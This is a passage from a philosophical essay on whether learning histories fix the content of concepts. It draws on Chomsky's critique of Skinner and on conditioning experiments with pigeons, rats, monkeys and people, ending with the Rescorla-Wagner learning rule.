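Skinner defined a reinforcing stimulus by its power to strengthen behaviour. Chomsky accepts this definition for laboratory studies of how often and in what pattern food should follow a response. But the definition makes the law that reinforcement strengthens responses a tautology. Skinner also made the more interesting claim that nobody learns to speak, or goes on speaking, without reinforcement. That claim is informative only if we can identify a reinforcer without first seeing what it strengthened.

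In the rat's box we can identify the reinforcer, because a food pellet is a physical object that reaches the rat. The examples Chomsky collected from *Verbal Behavior* are very different. A writer's reinforcement may come from readers in later centuries. People can find it reinforcing to describe pleasant circumstances that have not occurred, or to "hear" their own names when nobody has mentioned them. In these cases the reinforcer need not reach the person or even exist, as long as she imagines it or hopes for it. Chomsky concluded that "X is reinforced by Y" was being used in place of "X wants Y", "X likes Y" and "X wishes that Y were the case", and obscured the differences among them.

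Skinner's account of threats has the same problem. He explained the response to "Your money or your life" by a history in which similar threats had come before injury and the right response had ended them. Chomsky jokes that nobody could then respond properly without "a past history of being killed". A defender could reply that the victim had faced milder threats before. Still, the obvious explanation is that she hands over her purse because she thinks the robber may kill her.

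Chomsky also cited evidence that animals learn without reinforcement, if reinforcement is identified independently of the learning. In an experiment by Hugh Blodgett, rats explored a maze without food. When Blodgett added food, their errors dropped sharply compared with those of rats that had not explored the maze. In another experiment, monkeys learned to tell objects apart when their only reward was thirty seconds of looking out of a window. Some theorists replied that exploring satisfies a drive of its own. Chomsky thought this reply made the theory empty if the only evidence for the drive was that the animals had learned.

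### The two dilemmas

The argument about content can be set beside Chomsky's as follows.

| | Chomsky on speech | The argument about content |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Stimuli and past reinforcement determine what people say | Objective contingencies fix the content of a concept |
| Strict reading | An observer can identify the stimuli and reinforcers without knowing the response | An observer can record the contingency without knowing what the learner thinks |
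| Objection to it | One painting prompts many remarks, and many remarks bring no reward | Learners can share a contingency and acquire different concepts |
| Loose reading | The stimulus is what the speaker notices, and the reinforcer is what she wants | The contingency is the one the learner takes to hold |
| Objection to it | The theory restates ordinary talk about noticing and wanting | The account uses one state with content to explain another |

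In both cases a theorist starts with facts about a person's surroundings and, when these are not enough, turns to how the surroundings seem to that person. The writer who hopes for readers in later centuries fits the comparison best. Those readers can affect what she writes today only because she thinks about them, so the contingency that matters is apparent rather than objective.

The painting example fits less well, because its viewer need not be wrong about anything. What she says depends on which of the painting's many properties she picks out, so she is more like the pigeon that saw only red triangles than the mushroom trainee who misjudged what earned praise. Chomsky's discussion of stimuli is therefore mostly about underdetermination. Only his discussion of reinforcement comes close to mismatch, and even there he does not describe a learner who has misread her training.

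The loose readings also fail for different reasons. Chomsky objects to the pretence that a change of vocabulary has made notions like noticing and wanting more objective. He has nothing against the notions themselves, and "She noticed that it was Dutch" may be true. A psychologist could therefore drop the pretence and study what people notice, but this would not help a philosopher who wants to explain content without assuming any, because noticing that a painting is Dutch is already a state about Dutch paintings.

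### Predicting speech and fixing content

Skinner wanted to predict and control what people say, whereas a learning-history account is meant to explain what makes a concept about one thing and not another. Success at either task does not guarantee success at the other. For example, a burn is sunburn because the sun caused it, but knowing this does not tell us whether the patient will complain or avoid the sun. Someone who had measured the damage to the skin might predict every wince without knowing whether the sun or a lamp had caused the burn.

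Suppose a woman's concept DUTCH is about Dutch things because of lessons she had in a museum. She now looks at a Vermeer and says "Tilted". This may be a problem for a theory that was supposed to predict her remark, but it doesn't count against the claim about her concept, which she wasn't using. Dretske's account of the rat likewise explains what the rat's internal state represents and why that state came to cause pressing. It doesn't imply that the rat will press whenever the light is on, since the rat may have just eaten.

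A footnote in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* illustrates the opposite case, where an account might predict behaviour and still miss content. Skinner paraphrased "I am looking for my glasses" as, roughly, a report that the speaker is doing things that have led to finding his glasses before. Chomsky objected that a man may be looking for them for the first time, or may behave in the same way when looking for his watch. If Skinner's theory correctly predicted every drawer the man opened, but he gave up before finding anything, we could not tell from those predictions which object he was looking for. A fuller theory might specify what would have made him stop, but it would have to describe more than the search that took place.

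In *The Case Against B. F. Skinner 45 years Later*, Virués-Ortega (2006) interviewed Chomsky about his review of Skinner. Chomsky said that behaviour is evidence and "not what you are studying" (quoted in Palmer). A theorist of content can agree, since she treats the way a trainee sorts mushrooms as evidence of the trainee's concept.

Palmer complains that the philosophers Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis, in a 1999 survey of theories of concepts, dismissed the view that concepts are behavioural abilities in a footnote citing Chomsky. The dismissal is reasonable if the view is that having a belief or a concept consists in a tendency to act. As Chomsky pointed out, someone can firmly believe that many of Sophocles' plays are lost without having any tendency to act on that belief. But a learning-history account need not define a concept as a tendency to act. It explains where the concept's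 content came from, and the concept could still be an internal state that rarely affects behaviour.

Parts of Chomsky's review do threaten learning-history accounts if we apply them to the lesson in which a word is learned, rather than to later speech. Suppose a pupil learns "Dutch" from one dark old painting in a gilt frame. Chomsky remarks that properties are "free for the asking", and the painting has many that the pupil could connect with the word. The same problem arises when a pigeon is trained on red triangles, because it could learn to respond to the color or to the shape.

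Blodgett's rats apparently learned the layout of the maze before they found any food in it. This is awkward for Dretske's 1988 account in particular, because that account relies on reward to give internal states their functions. If what the rats had learned already had content, that content did not come from recruitment by food. Dretske could say that exploring is itself rewarding, but he would then need evidence of the reward other than the learning. The finding is less of a problem for his 1981 account, which requires only that learning make a state sensitive to something, and this can happen without a reward.

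Chomsky speculated that the brain, given a few applications of a term, might automatically extend it to "a class of complexly related instances". If he is right, a child who hears "dog" applied to three dogs applies it to dogs in general because of how her brain works. Had she heard the word applied to three cats, she would presumably have applied it to cats in general. So even on Chomsky's view, her history would help to explain which concept she acquired, but could not fully explain it.

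### The behaviourists' replies

Skinner did not reply to the review. In a lecture included in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's extended edition of *Verbal Behavior*, he recalled reading "half a dozen pages" and deciding that Chomsky had missed the point. The psychologist Kenneth MacCorquodale published a detailed reply in 1970. Palmer, a behaviourist who admits that he is a partisan, calls MacCorquodale's reply devastating.

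MacCorquodale granted that Skinner's book was an untested hypothesis, but pointed out that it may still be true. He thought we should expect laws found in the laboratory to hold outside it until we find that they don't. Palmer compares this with Newton's laws of motion, which look false outside the laboratory if we take them literally. A cart stops soon after we stop pushing it. We conclude that other forces are acting on the cart, not that physicists use the word "force" as a metaphor. Skinner also rejected the metaphorical reading. Chomsky later wrote that Skinner, in calling a hobby reinforcing, surely did not mean that it would make the behaviour leading to it more probable. Skinner noted, "That is precisely what I *did* claim."

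According to MacCorquodale, Chomsky also wrote as if each controlling variable had to act alone, whereas Skinner repeatedly said that several act together. In Palmer's example, laughter reinforces telling a joke, but we shouldn't expect the teller to repeat it at once to the same people. The effect appears when she meets a new audience. Similarly, the viewer of the painting is more likely to say "Dutch" if someone has just asked where the picture comes from, and "Tilted" if she has just hung it. An observer could know these things before she spoke, so Skinner did not have to invent a new property of the painting to explain each remark.

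MacCorquodale argued case by case that Skinner's terms are more objective than everyday ones. The way to show this for stimuli is by experiment. Suppose an experimenter shows a viewer 80 paintings and asks where each one is from.

| Painting | Number shown | She says "Dutch" |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch interior | 20 | 19 |
| Dutch landscape | 20 | 3 |
| French interior | 20 | 17 |
| French landscape | 20 | 2 |

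She says "Dutch" to 36 of the 40 interiors and 5 of the 40 landscapes, a difference of 0.90 − 0.125 = 0.775. For country of origin, the difference is only 22/40 − 19/40 = 0.075. Her answers evidently depend on whether the picture shows a room. The experimenter can predict that she will probably call the next French interior "Dutch". He used her earlier answers to find the controlling property, but he can make this prediction before she answers.

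This is a good reply to the charge that behaviourists can identify a stimulus only after the response. But Chomsky had allowed for exceptions in "highly artificial cases", and 80 paintings chosen to separate rooms from nationality are artificial. In a 1973 footnote answering MacCorquodale, he said he had argued that Skinner's claims were false if taken literally and vacuous otherwise, and had not been trying to disprove them with data. He thought MacCorquodale had merely shown how often a vacuous reading was possible. That criticism seems fair to apply to Skinner's remark about "Dutch", for which Skinner offered no experiment. Another defender of Skinner, the psychologist William Wiest, had said in 1967 that the stimuli and reinforcers in an interpretation need only be plausible. Palmer also accepts that behaviourist accounts of complex cases are speculative. So for most ordinary conversation,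 the controlling stimulus remains a guess, though someone could sometimes test it.

### What experiments on control can add

A learning-history theorist cannot identify content from such experiments alone, because the viewer's answers, like the mushroom trainee's, fit two readings. If she means Dutch and has been relying on a poor clue, 37 of her 80 answers were errors; if she uses "Dutch" to mean interior, only nine were. A theorist who always chose the property that most controls a person's answers would roughly be choosing the reading with the fewest mistakes, and so could not allow that someone is regularly wrong about Dutch painting.

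Adding more controlling variables makes it harder to tell which ones determine an utterance's content. The viewer's answer, "Dutch", depends partly on the experimenter's question but is not about the question. MacCorquodale had no reason to separate the causes that determine content from the others, because every cause of an utterance helps predict it.

MacCorquodale also said that psychologists can predict behaviour without knowing how the speaker's internal structure produces it. Even if true, this does not help Dretske, whose theory is about an internal state and what it indicates. On this point Dretske is closer to Chomsky than to the behaviourists.

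The experimental reply is more useful for showing that training affects what a person responds to. An experimenter could teach one group with Dutch pictures that are nearly all interiors, and another with equal numbers of interiors and landscapes from each country. If only the first group later calls French interiors "Dutch", the difference in training explains why interiors came to control their answers. Dretske needs causal claims of this kind, which do not mention what anyone thought the praise depended on. But these claims would not explain why two pupils in the same group learned to respond differently.

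Chomsky mentions a result that supports the behaviourists here. In several experiments, people produced more plural nouns when the experimenter said "good" after each one, usually without being aware of it. He doubted that this revealed much about normal speech. But if the speakers were unaware, the objective contingency changed what they said even though they had no beliefs about it. The claim that learners respond only to contingencies they believe in would then be too strong, even for adults who can form such beliefs.

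## Experiments in which the learned rule differs from the rewarded one

The trainee who thinks that praise follows brown caps is an invented example, but real learners often learn something other than what their trainer intended. Examples of learners who learn different things from the same objective contingency are easy to find, but it is harder to show that they do so because they believe different contingencies hold. Some of the best-known examples have another explanation.

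### Two pigeons and one picture

In 1961 George Reynolds trained two pigeons to peck at a small lit disc. The disc alternated every three minutes between a white triangle on a red background and a white circle on a green background. Pecking at the triangle on red brought food about once every three minutes on average, and pecking at the circle on green brought nothing. After six sessions, Reynolds stopped the food and showed the shapes on a black background and the colours without shapes (Vila and Monroy, 2015, *La atención en el pichón después de 50 años*). One pigeon pecked mostly at the triangle and the other mostly at red. Neither pecked much at the circle or at green.

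The rewards in Reynolds's experiment underdetermined what the two birds would learn. Each bird learned a rule consistent with its training, and Vila and Monroy point out that Reynolds gave no experimental reason for the difference between the birds' rules.

In a second experiment, Reynolds changed which feature controlled the pecking by rewarding only one feature at a time. Triangles brought food when a green side lamp was on, and red brought food when a yellow one was on. Colour then controlled the birds' pecks only under the yellow lamp. So training can select a feature when the reward contingency favours one, which gives some support to learning-history theories.

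Later experiments using the original procedure gave slightly different results. Wilkie and Masson (1976), in *Attention in the pigeon*, used the same two pictures and tested the parts without food. According to Vila and Monroy, Wilkie and Masson's birds favoured colour over shape, as did the birds in two other repetitions. Wilkie and Masson also measured how quickly each bird learned when a single part signalled food. By that measure, both parts of the rewarded picture could control pecking, including a part that had seemed to have no effect.

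In 1979 Kendall and Mills found something similar. Their pigeons pecked more at the rewarded colour than at the rewarded shape, but they pecked less at that colour when it appeared with the unrewarded shape. Birds that had learned nothing about shape would have had no reason to peck less. Reynolds's pigeons may therefore have learned about both features and acted on only one of them in his test. If so, it is too simple to say that one learned red and the other learned triangles.

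Vila and Monroy repeated the experiment with four psychology students. Each student had thirty seconds to escape from a collapsing Maya temple on a computer screen by clicking on a hidden spot. The spot lay in the right angle of a triangle, next to a purple glyph, so both the corner and the glyph marked it. When Vila and Monroy showed the triangle and the glyphs separately, all four students relied more on the glyph. In a second experiment, they changed a physical property of the glyphs, and students relied more on the triangle. The samples are small, but the reversal suggests that people, too, learn whichever of two equally good cues stands out more.

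### Five coloured circles

In Reynolds's training, the two features always appeared together. Castro, Albrecht-Buehler and Wasserman (2026), in *Focused and distributed*, gave six pigeons pictures in which one feature indicated the category more reliably than any other. Each picture was a ring of five coloured circles, and the bird earned food by pecking the button for the right category, A or B. One circle always had its category's colour. Of the other four, three had the colour typical of the category and one, which varied from picture to picture, had the colour typical of the other category.

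Suppose a pigeon pecks the button for A. If the reliable circle has A's colour, the peck always brings food, and if it has B's colour, the peck never does. For any one of the other circles the relation is weaker:

ΔP (reliable circle) = 1 − 0 = 1

ΔP (any other circle) = 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5

A pigeon could still get every picture right without the reliable circle, because most of the other four circles always had the correct category's colours. Both rules earn food every time, so a successful bird could have learned either one.

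All six birds took between 5 and 36 days to learn to choose correctly on at least 90% of the pictures in each category. Castro and colleagues then tested them with altered pictures, giving food for every choice so that the test would not teach the birds which answer to prefer. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the reliable circle or, when it was missing, the other four. It shows the average for all six birds and the scores of the two fastest learners.

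| Test picture | All six birds | Bird 56Y | Bird 30Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable circle alone | 80% | 89% | 83% |
| Other four circles alone | 58% | 51% | 60% |
| Reliable circle against most of the others | 76% | 94% | 85% |

Castro and colleagues also estimated how much weight each bird gave to each circle, using a model that compares a new picture with remembered training pictures. The five weights w₁ to w₅ add up to 1, and a single number describes how evenly a bird spread them:

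spread = −(w₁ log w₁ + … + w₅ log w₅) / log 5

The spread is 0 if all the weight falls on one circle and 1 if each circle gets a fifth of it. After the same kind of training, one bird had a spread of 0, bird 56Y had 0.22, and the other four ranged from 0.49 to 0.87.

Two of the pigeons went through a stage that more closely resembles the mushroom example. Early in training, the model gave each of them a spread of 0, with all the weight on a circle with a ΔP of 0.5 instead of the reliable one. A bird that relied on such a circle alone would earn food on 75% of trials while ignoring a perfect guide in the same picture. Both birds later came to use the reliable circle, apparently starting when they saw test pictures that showed it alone or left it out. Separating the features may therefore have helped these birds in the way that a better choice of mushrooms might help the trainee.

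If "takes" has the thin, causal sense, these two birds took it that food followed the wrong circle. Dretske's 1988 account can handle this the same way it handles the brown caps, because that circle did predict food to some extent.

Which feature controls a bird's behavior at a given moment is also hard to determine, because the bird's pecks, its choices and the model can support different conclusions. Castro and colleagues recorded where the birds pecked on each picture, as a substitute for tracking their gaze. In an early test, 30Y chose correctly every time the reliable circle appeared alone, although only 23% of his pecks had landed on that circle the day before. Bird 56Y also chose correctly every time in that test and aimed most of her pecks at the reliable circle, yet the model gave her a spread of 0.72. *Digital embryos*, a study of how pigeons sort computer-generated shapes, likewise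 found that different birds pecked at different features.

### Food on a timer

Pigeons that follow an imperfect cue have some support for it in their history of rewards, but the birds in Skinner's *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948) seemed to have none for their habits. Skinner put each of eight hungry pigeons in a cage for a few minutes a day, and a timer delivered food every 15 seconds whatever the bird did. Six developed habits so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly in counting them. One turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

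Skinner thought pigeons fed on a timer developed habits by accident. If a bird happens to be turning when food arrives, it turns more often, which makes it more likely to be turning when food next arrives. One pigeon, fed once a minute, came to hop from its right foot to its left. After Skinner switched off the timer, it hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped. The hopping returned when he restarted the timer. After he extinguished the hopping again and restarted the timer once more, the bird began walking about the cage instead.

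The timer delivered food regardless of what the birds did, so food was as likely after hopping as after anything else, and hopping had a ΔP of 0. Skinner used "contingent" more loosely, saying that to call a reward contingent on a response may mean only that it follows the response. In that sense the accidents were contingencies, but in the sense used here, food did not depend on hopping. If the bird took food to depend on hopping, the mismatch is as complete as it is for the trainee who decides that praise follows mushrooms on the left.

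Skinner wrote only that the bird behaves "as if there were a causal relation" between its behaviour and the food. His explanation does not require the bird to have any belief about what brings food. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, cast doubt on his claim that accidental pairings of behaviour and food shaped what the birds did. They fed four pigeons regardless of what the birds did, every 12 seconds on one schedule and at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds on another. Two more pigeons had to peck a key for food. An observer pressed buttons to record what each bird was doing from second to second.

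Soon after eating, the birds turned in circles, flapped their wings or paced along the wall. Later in the interval they switched to another activity, nearly always pecking at the wall that held the feeder, and usually continued until food came. The turning and flapping rarely coincided with food, so food could not have strengthened them in the way Skinner supposed. Staddon and Simmelhag suggest that some of the rituals Skinner saw in his birds may have been early-interval behaviour of this kind.

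The pecking is also hard for Skinner to explain. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the feeder opening, and this was also what they were most often doing when food arrived. By Skinner's reasoning the habit should have grown stronger, but it disappeared abruptly and pecking replaced it. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, having never pecked in the earlier ones. Once a bird began pecking, it never settled on anything else, though Staddon and Simmelhag watched the four birds for another 45 to 140 sessions.

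Food in these experiments depended on the time since the last feeding, and the pigeons followed that contingency closely. On the irregular schedule, no interval between feedings lasted between 13 and 21 seconds. Two of the birds pecked slightly less at about that time after a feeding, when food was never due, and one of them briefly went back to turning in circles. This is good evidence against treating the birds as simply mistaken. They may have learned when food came without forming any belief about whether pecking caused it.

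Staddon and Simmelhag proposed that pigeons peck before food because pigeons peck at food, and whatever predicts food comes to prompt the same action. They admitted that this does not explain some findings, such as why the pecks landed on the wall and not in the feeder. Another experimenter's pigeons had also learned to peck a key that signalled relief from shock, although shock does not obviously make pigeons peck. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) still described the accidental-reward and substitution accounts as the two leading explanations. Skinner did not change his view. In an excerpt on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection* page, he says he had repeated the demonstration many times, often in lectures, and that the form of the ritual was always unpredictable.

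An experiment from 1969, which Staddon and Simmelhag also discuss, makes the pigeon's point of view even harder to read from its behaviour. If a key lights up for a few seconds before each feeding, pigeons begin to peck the key although they don't need to. Williams and Williams arranged that a peck turned off the light and cancelled the food. On each trial the contingency between pecking and food was then as unfavourable as it could be:

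ΔP = P(food | peck) − P(food | no peck) = 0 − 1 = −1

The pigeons continued to peck, even though they lost food every time they did. The more plausible explanation is that they had correctly learned that the light often comes before food, and that pigeons peck at signals of food whether or not pecking helps them. Another is that they took pecking to bring food. The behaviour fits both explanations, so it does not establish that the learned rule differed from the rewarded one.

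### False ideas that earn rewards

Experimenters can ask people what they think brings reward. In 1961 the psychologist Don Dulany did this in the kind of experiment Chomsky mentioned, where the experimenter approves of each plural noun a subject says. Dulany questioned his subjects more closely than earlier experimenters had, and found that some thought they won approval by staying within one category of words, for example by following one kind of jewel with another.

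This idea was false but profitable, because somebody who has just said "rubies" and wants to stay with jewels will probably say "emeralds" and not "emerald". Suppose a speaker produces 100 words. Sixty continue the category of the word before, and 48 of these are plural. Of the other forty, 12 are plural. The experimenter approves of every plural, so ΔP is 1 for plurals, and for staying in a category it is:

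ΔP = 48/60 − 12/40 = 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50

In the mushroom example, the teacher chose the mushrooms and so determined how well brown caps predicted praise. Here the speaker's own habits create the correlation that supports her idea. As long as she lists jewels in the plural, she keeps getting approval and has little reason to revise her idea.

Dulany found that people with this idea produced more plurals and that those without it did not improve. An investigator who asked only whether they knew the rule about plurals would have classed them all as unaware. The plural-noun experiments are therefore weak evidence that reward changes what adults say when they have no beliefs about the reward. People's reports are also imperfect evidence, because a person may invent an explanation when an experimenter asks for one, and it may have played no part in what she did.

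Experimenters can avoid some of this doubt by supplying the beliefs themselves. In 1966 Arnold Kaufman, Alan Baron and Rosemarie Kopp paid people for a simple manual response. Everyone was on the same schedule, in which money became available after unpredictable waits averaging one minute and the next response earned it. The experimenters told one group the truth, another that money was available exactly once a minute, and another that it came after an average of about 150 responses. In *Social Learning Theory* (1977), the psychologist Albert Bandura reports that people who heard the truth made about 65 responses a minute, those who thought money was available every minute made about 6, and those who thought it depended on the number of responses made about 259.

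This is a fairly pure case of mismatch, since the groups had the same contingency but the experimenters had told them different things about it. The contingency also did little to correct them. At 6 evenly spaced responses a minute, a person would collect each reward about 5 seconds after it became available. If the next wait began only when she collected it, she would earn about 55 rewards an hour. At 259 responses a minute, she would earn nearly 60. The fast group made 43 times as many responses for about 8% more money, and nothing in the rewards made this obvious.

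So people can act for a long time on an apparent contingency that differs from the objective one. But like the taxpayer, these groups and Dulany's subjects were using concepts they already had, such as minutes and jewels. The experiments therefore give much less direct support to the claim that a mistake about reward determines the content of a new concept.

### Learning that people cannot report

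In 1974 the psychologist William Brewer generalised from results like Dulany's in a review called *There Is No Convincing Evidence for Operant or Classical Conditioning in Adult Humans*. He accepted that adults change their behaviour in conditioning experiments, but argued that they do so because they work out, or are told, what follows what. For example, if a tone has regularly come before a shock, a person's skin responds to the tone. When the experimenter tells her that there will be no more shocks, the response usually drops at once, before she has heard the tone without a shock. A habit that reward and punishment had built up gradually should fade more slowly.

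Some people can learn a task even though they can't remember anything they work out about it. In 2005 Peter Bayley, Jennifer Frascino and Larry Squire reported on two patients with large lesions of the medial temporal lobe, a brain area needed for remembering facts and events. The patients repeatedly saw eight pairs of objects and had to pick the correct object in each. Healthy people learn such a list quickly. The patients learned it over many weeks, even though at the start of each session they could not describe the task, the instructions or the objects.

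The two patients' learning seems to me a serious exception to the claim that people learn only by forming a view of the contingency. One could reply that a belief need not last from one session to the next, and that a patient who saw a particular pair might briefly think the object on the left was correct and choose it for that reason. But a remembered view about which choices had been correct cannot have produced that thought, so weeks of correction had changed the patient in some other way. We cannot tell from two patients and one task how much ordinary learning is like this.

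The psychologists Chris Mitchell, Jan De Houwer and Peter Lovibond defended a view close to Brewer's in 2009. They proposed that people learn associations by forming propositions, such as "the tone comes before the shock", through effortful reasoning, and they saw no need for a second process that links events automatically. Their critics cited amnesic patients and experiments in which people's reflexes did not match their expectations. In one, published by Pierre Perruchet in 1985, a puff of air to the eye followed a tone on half the trials. After several puffs in a row, people expected another puff less, as in the gambler's fallacy, but were more likely to blink at the tone. If their expectations had caused the blinks, they should have blinked less often. Defenders of the single process reply that a run of recent puffs may make people readier to blink, whatever they have learned about the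 tone.

Experiments that hide the contingency from healthy people have not proved the critics right. In 2020 Gaëtan Mertens and Iris Engelhard reviewed 41 studies of fear conditioning that had tried to do this. Most had methodological weaknesses, such as poor measures of what people had noticed, and the better studies were less likely to report learning without awareness. Mertens and Engelhard also found signs that unsuccessful experiments had gone unpublished, and concluded that there was no convincing evidence for fear conditioning without awareness. Their conclusion covers only fear conditioning in people with intact memories, so it does not apply to the patients' slow learning.

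Pigeons cannot report a rule, but experimenters can look for signs that they use one. *Categorization*, a review of research on animals, describes an experiment with discs of stripes that varied in width and tilt. The right answer depended on only one of these dimensions for eight pigeons, and on the combination of both for another eight. People usually find the one-dimensional task easier, presumably because they can test simple rules such as "wide stripes go left", but the two groups of pigeons learned at the same speed. A pigeon can still come to depend on a single feature, as one of Castro and colleagues' birds did, but it may do so without ever considering a rule.

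The premise that learning follows apparent contingencies is therefore well supported for healthy adults, at least in tasks where they can form a view about what brings reward. It is probably false of the amnesic patients if "apparent" requires a view they can remember and report. The pigeon experiments can be explained without such a view, so a pigeon may take food to follow red only in the thin sense, which doesn't require one.

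### Monkeys and pictures of people

Most of these experiments test which cue controls a response, whereas the argument is about concepts. Experiments with photographs come closer to testing concepts, because no single simple feature separates the rewarded pictures from the rest. In *The Person Concept in Monkeys (Cebus apella)*, D'Amato and Van Sant (1988) trained seven monkeys to respond differently to slides with and without people. After training on 20 to 100 examples, the monkeys sorted new slides significantly better than chance on first seeing them. Three of them also did well with a separate collection of slides.

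The monkeys sorted new slides correctly, so they had not merely memorised the old ones. This does not show that they had a concept of people, because any visible feature common in pictures of people will also be common in new ones. The monkeys' mistakes suggested that they were relying partly on patches of red. The rewarded property was the presence of a person, and red was an imperfect guide to it, as brown caps were to edible mushrooms. This seems closer to mismatch than to underdetermination, since some slides had red patches and no people. But red and reward may not have conflicted often enough in training for the monkeys to learn that red was a poor guide.

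As with the child and the fox, the errors do not show what the monkeys were thinking. They may have had a concept of people and used red as a clue, or they may have learned only a loose collection of visible features that included red. Showing them people without red would measure how much the monkeys depend on red, but would not determine which of these descriptions is right.

Better designs can make simple cues less useful. In *Concept Learning of Ecological and Artificial Stimuli in Rhesus Macaques*, Altschul, Jensen and Terrace worried that monkeys who seem to have concepts may have learned only which cues bring reward, and that no later analysis of the results can exclude this. They trained seven macaques to touch four pictures, each from a different category, in a fixed order. They drew the pictures at random from large collections and, in some conditions, changed them on every trial.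 The monkeys still managed to put them in order. A single cue such as red would not be enough for this, since a monkey has to tell each category from three others. But four separate cues might be enough, and probably no amount of success at sorting could exclude every such set.

In earlier experiments, monkeys learned to respond to dots that moved like living things. *No Evidence That Monkeys Attribute Mental States to Animated Shapes*, a study of whether monkeys see goals in the movements of simple shapes, points out that thousands of training trials may have taught those monkeys only that certain kinds of movement bring reward. Its remedy is to watch what monkeys look at when nobody is rewarding them. In two other studies, for example, marmosets looked longer when another marmoset, or a robot that resembled one, acted against its apparent goal, but not when a black box did the same. No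 trainer had taught them to look longer, so their looking cannot be a learned way to get food. Even so, a longer look shows only that something was unexpected. Experimenters still have to determine whether the marmoset expected the other animal to pursue a goal or merely to keep moving in the same direction.

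## Whether taking a contingency to hold already requires concepts

Pigeons and marmosets cannot tell an experimenter what they take to bring reward, so it is unclear how much we assume when we say that they take anything to bring it. This matters because a learning-history theorist may retreat to the view that the apparent contingency, the one the animal takes to hold, fixes content. Critics object that the theorist is then using one state with content to explain another.

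Explaining a concept's content by the contingency the learner took to hold is circular only if taking it to hold requires that same concept, or one that depends on it. Suppose the mushroom trainee's new concept BLICK is about brown caps because she took praise to follow brown caps. The explanation is circular if she could do that only by using BLICK, but not if she used her old concept BROWN, although BROWN still needs explaining. If all it took was a brain that reacts to brown things and changes when praise arrives, she may not have used any concept.

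### Biases that are not beliefs

The mushroom trainee may have settled on brown caps because she could see them and had no indicator of edibility for praise to recruit. A trainee with a keener nose might have settled on the smell. An observer could find out which indicators each trainee has without asking what she thinks. The two trainees take different contingencies to hold, in the thin causal sense of "take", because their sensory abilities differ, not because their beliefs do.

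The available indicators seldom leave just one candidate. The pigeon in the box, for example, could detect both red and triangles. A sense of similarity may narrow the choice. A reader's comment on *Fodor on Concepts* (2013), a linguistics blog post, describes the philosopher W. V. Quine's view that learners generalise along innate dimensions of similarity, which he took to be sensory. If a red circle and a red triangle affect the pigeon's nervous system more similarly than a green triangle and a red triangle do, the pigeon will probably peck at the red circle, and it doesn't need a concept of similarity to do so.

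Children have biases of this kind too. *How to Acquire a Concept* (Margolis 1998) describes an experiment in which Ellen Markman and Jean Hutchinson showed two- and three-year-olds sets of pictures, such as a tennis shoe with a high-heeled shoe and a foot. When they asked the children to find another one that was the same, the children chose things of the same type no more often than chance. When they called the first picture "a kind of dax" and asked for another dax, the children chose the same type 83% of the time. In other studies, children extended new nouns to objects of the same shape. So a child who hears "dog" said of a spaniel is inclined to extend the word to some things and not others before anybody praises or corrects her. This could be described as an assumption about what words mean, but she might make many of the same choices if the word simply shifted her attention to shape.

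### Kamin's rats

Earlier training can also decide which of two detectable cues a learner picks up. To show this, Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, used hungry rats that pressed a bar for food at a steady rate. From time to time he presented a noise, a light or both for three minutes and then gave a brief shock, whatever the rat was doing. A rat that has learned to fear a signal presses less while it lasts, so he measured learning by a ratio:

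ratio = presses during the signal / (presses during the signal + presses in the three minutes before it)

The ratio is .50 if the signal makes no difference and 0 if the rat stops pressing altogether. After training, Kamin tested three groups with the light alone.

| Training, always followed by shock | Median ratio for the light |
|---|---|
| Noise 16 times, then noise with light 8 times | .45 |
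| Noise with light 8 times | .05 |
| Noise 24 times | .44 |

The first two groups both saw the light followed by shock eight times. The rats without earlier training came to fear the light, while those already trained with the noise reacted to it much like rats that had never seen it. Kamin called this blocking. He found it again when he swapped the light and the noise, and he mentions that a colleague got very similar results with pigeons working for food.

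Kamin's data showed that the rats noticed the light, which refuted his initial idea that the noise held their attention too firmly for them to do so. Of 153 rats trained on the noise, 106 were less afraid when the light first came on with it, 17 were more afraid and 30 showed no change. Rats also learned about the light very quickly when it provided new information. In one group, shock no longer followed the noise when the light accompanied it, and by the second such trial the median ratio had risen from .02 to .31. In rats that heard the noise alone without shock, it was still .02.

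Kamin suggested instead that the light was redundant because the noise already predicted the shock, but other explanations are possible. Pearce and Hall (1980) distinguish models in which an outcome that is already predicted no longer produces learning from models in which the cue can no longer be learned about. Neither kind of model requires the rat to form a belief about the light.

The blocked rats were not obviously mistaken. Shock followed the noise on all 16 trials without the light and all 8 trials with it, so the light made no difference. But blocking could produce a mismatch. Suppose that after the noise training Kamin had rewired the box so that the light triggered the shock, but had always sounded the noise with the light. The rats would have kept fearing the noise and learned little about the light, although the shock now depended on the light. This explanation doesn't refer to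 beliefs, and the bias comes from the rats' own history. A learning-history theorist can welcome it if she counts all of the rats' training, not only the trials with the light.

### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the idea that animals learn from surprise into a rule for each trial:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of the connection between a cue and an outcome such as food or shock, and ΔV is the change in V on one trial. α depends on how noticeable the cue is, and β depends on the outcome. λ is the greatest total strength the outcome can support, and ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present. Suppose αβ is 0.3 for both the noise and the light, and λ is 100.

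| Strength of the noise before the light joins it | ΣV | Change in the light on the first joint trial |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (fully trained) | 100 | 0.3 × (100 − 100) = 0 |
| 60 (partly trained) | 60 | 0.3 × (100 − 60) = 12 |
| 0 (untrained) | 0 | 0.3 × (100 − 0) = 30 |

If neither cue has been trained, each gains 30 on the first trial and 12 on the second, and they settle at 50 each. With these numbers, sixteen trials with the noise alone would bring it to 100 × (1 − 0.7¹⁶), or about 99.7, which leaves almost nothing for the light to gain. The middle row fits Kamin's finding that blocking was only partial when he stopped the noise training early.

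The rule also shows how two pigeons could learn different things from red triangles. If αβ is 0.4 for colour and 0.1 for shape, and every red triangle is followed by food, the strength of colour settles at 80 and that of shape at 20. In a pigeon with the two αβ values swapped, the strengths are swapped too. This could explain why Reynolds's two pigeons differed, although he did not establish that their αβ values differed in this way.

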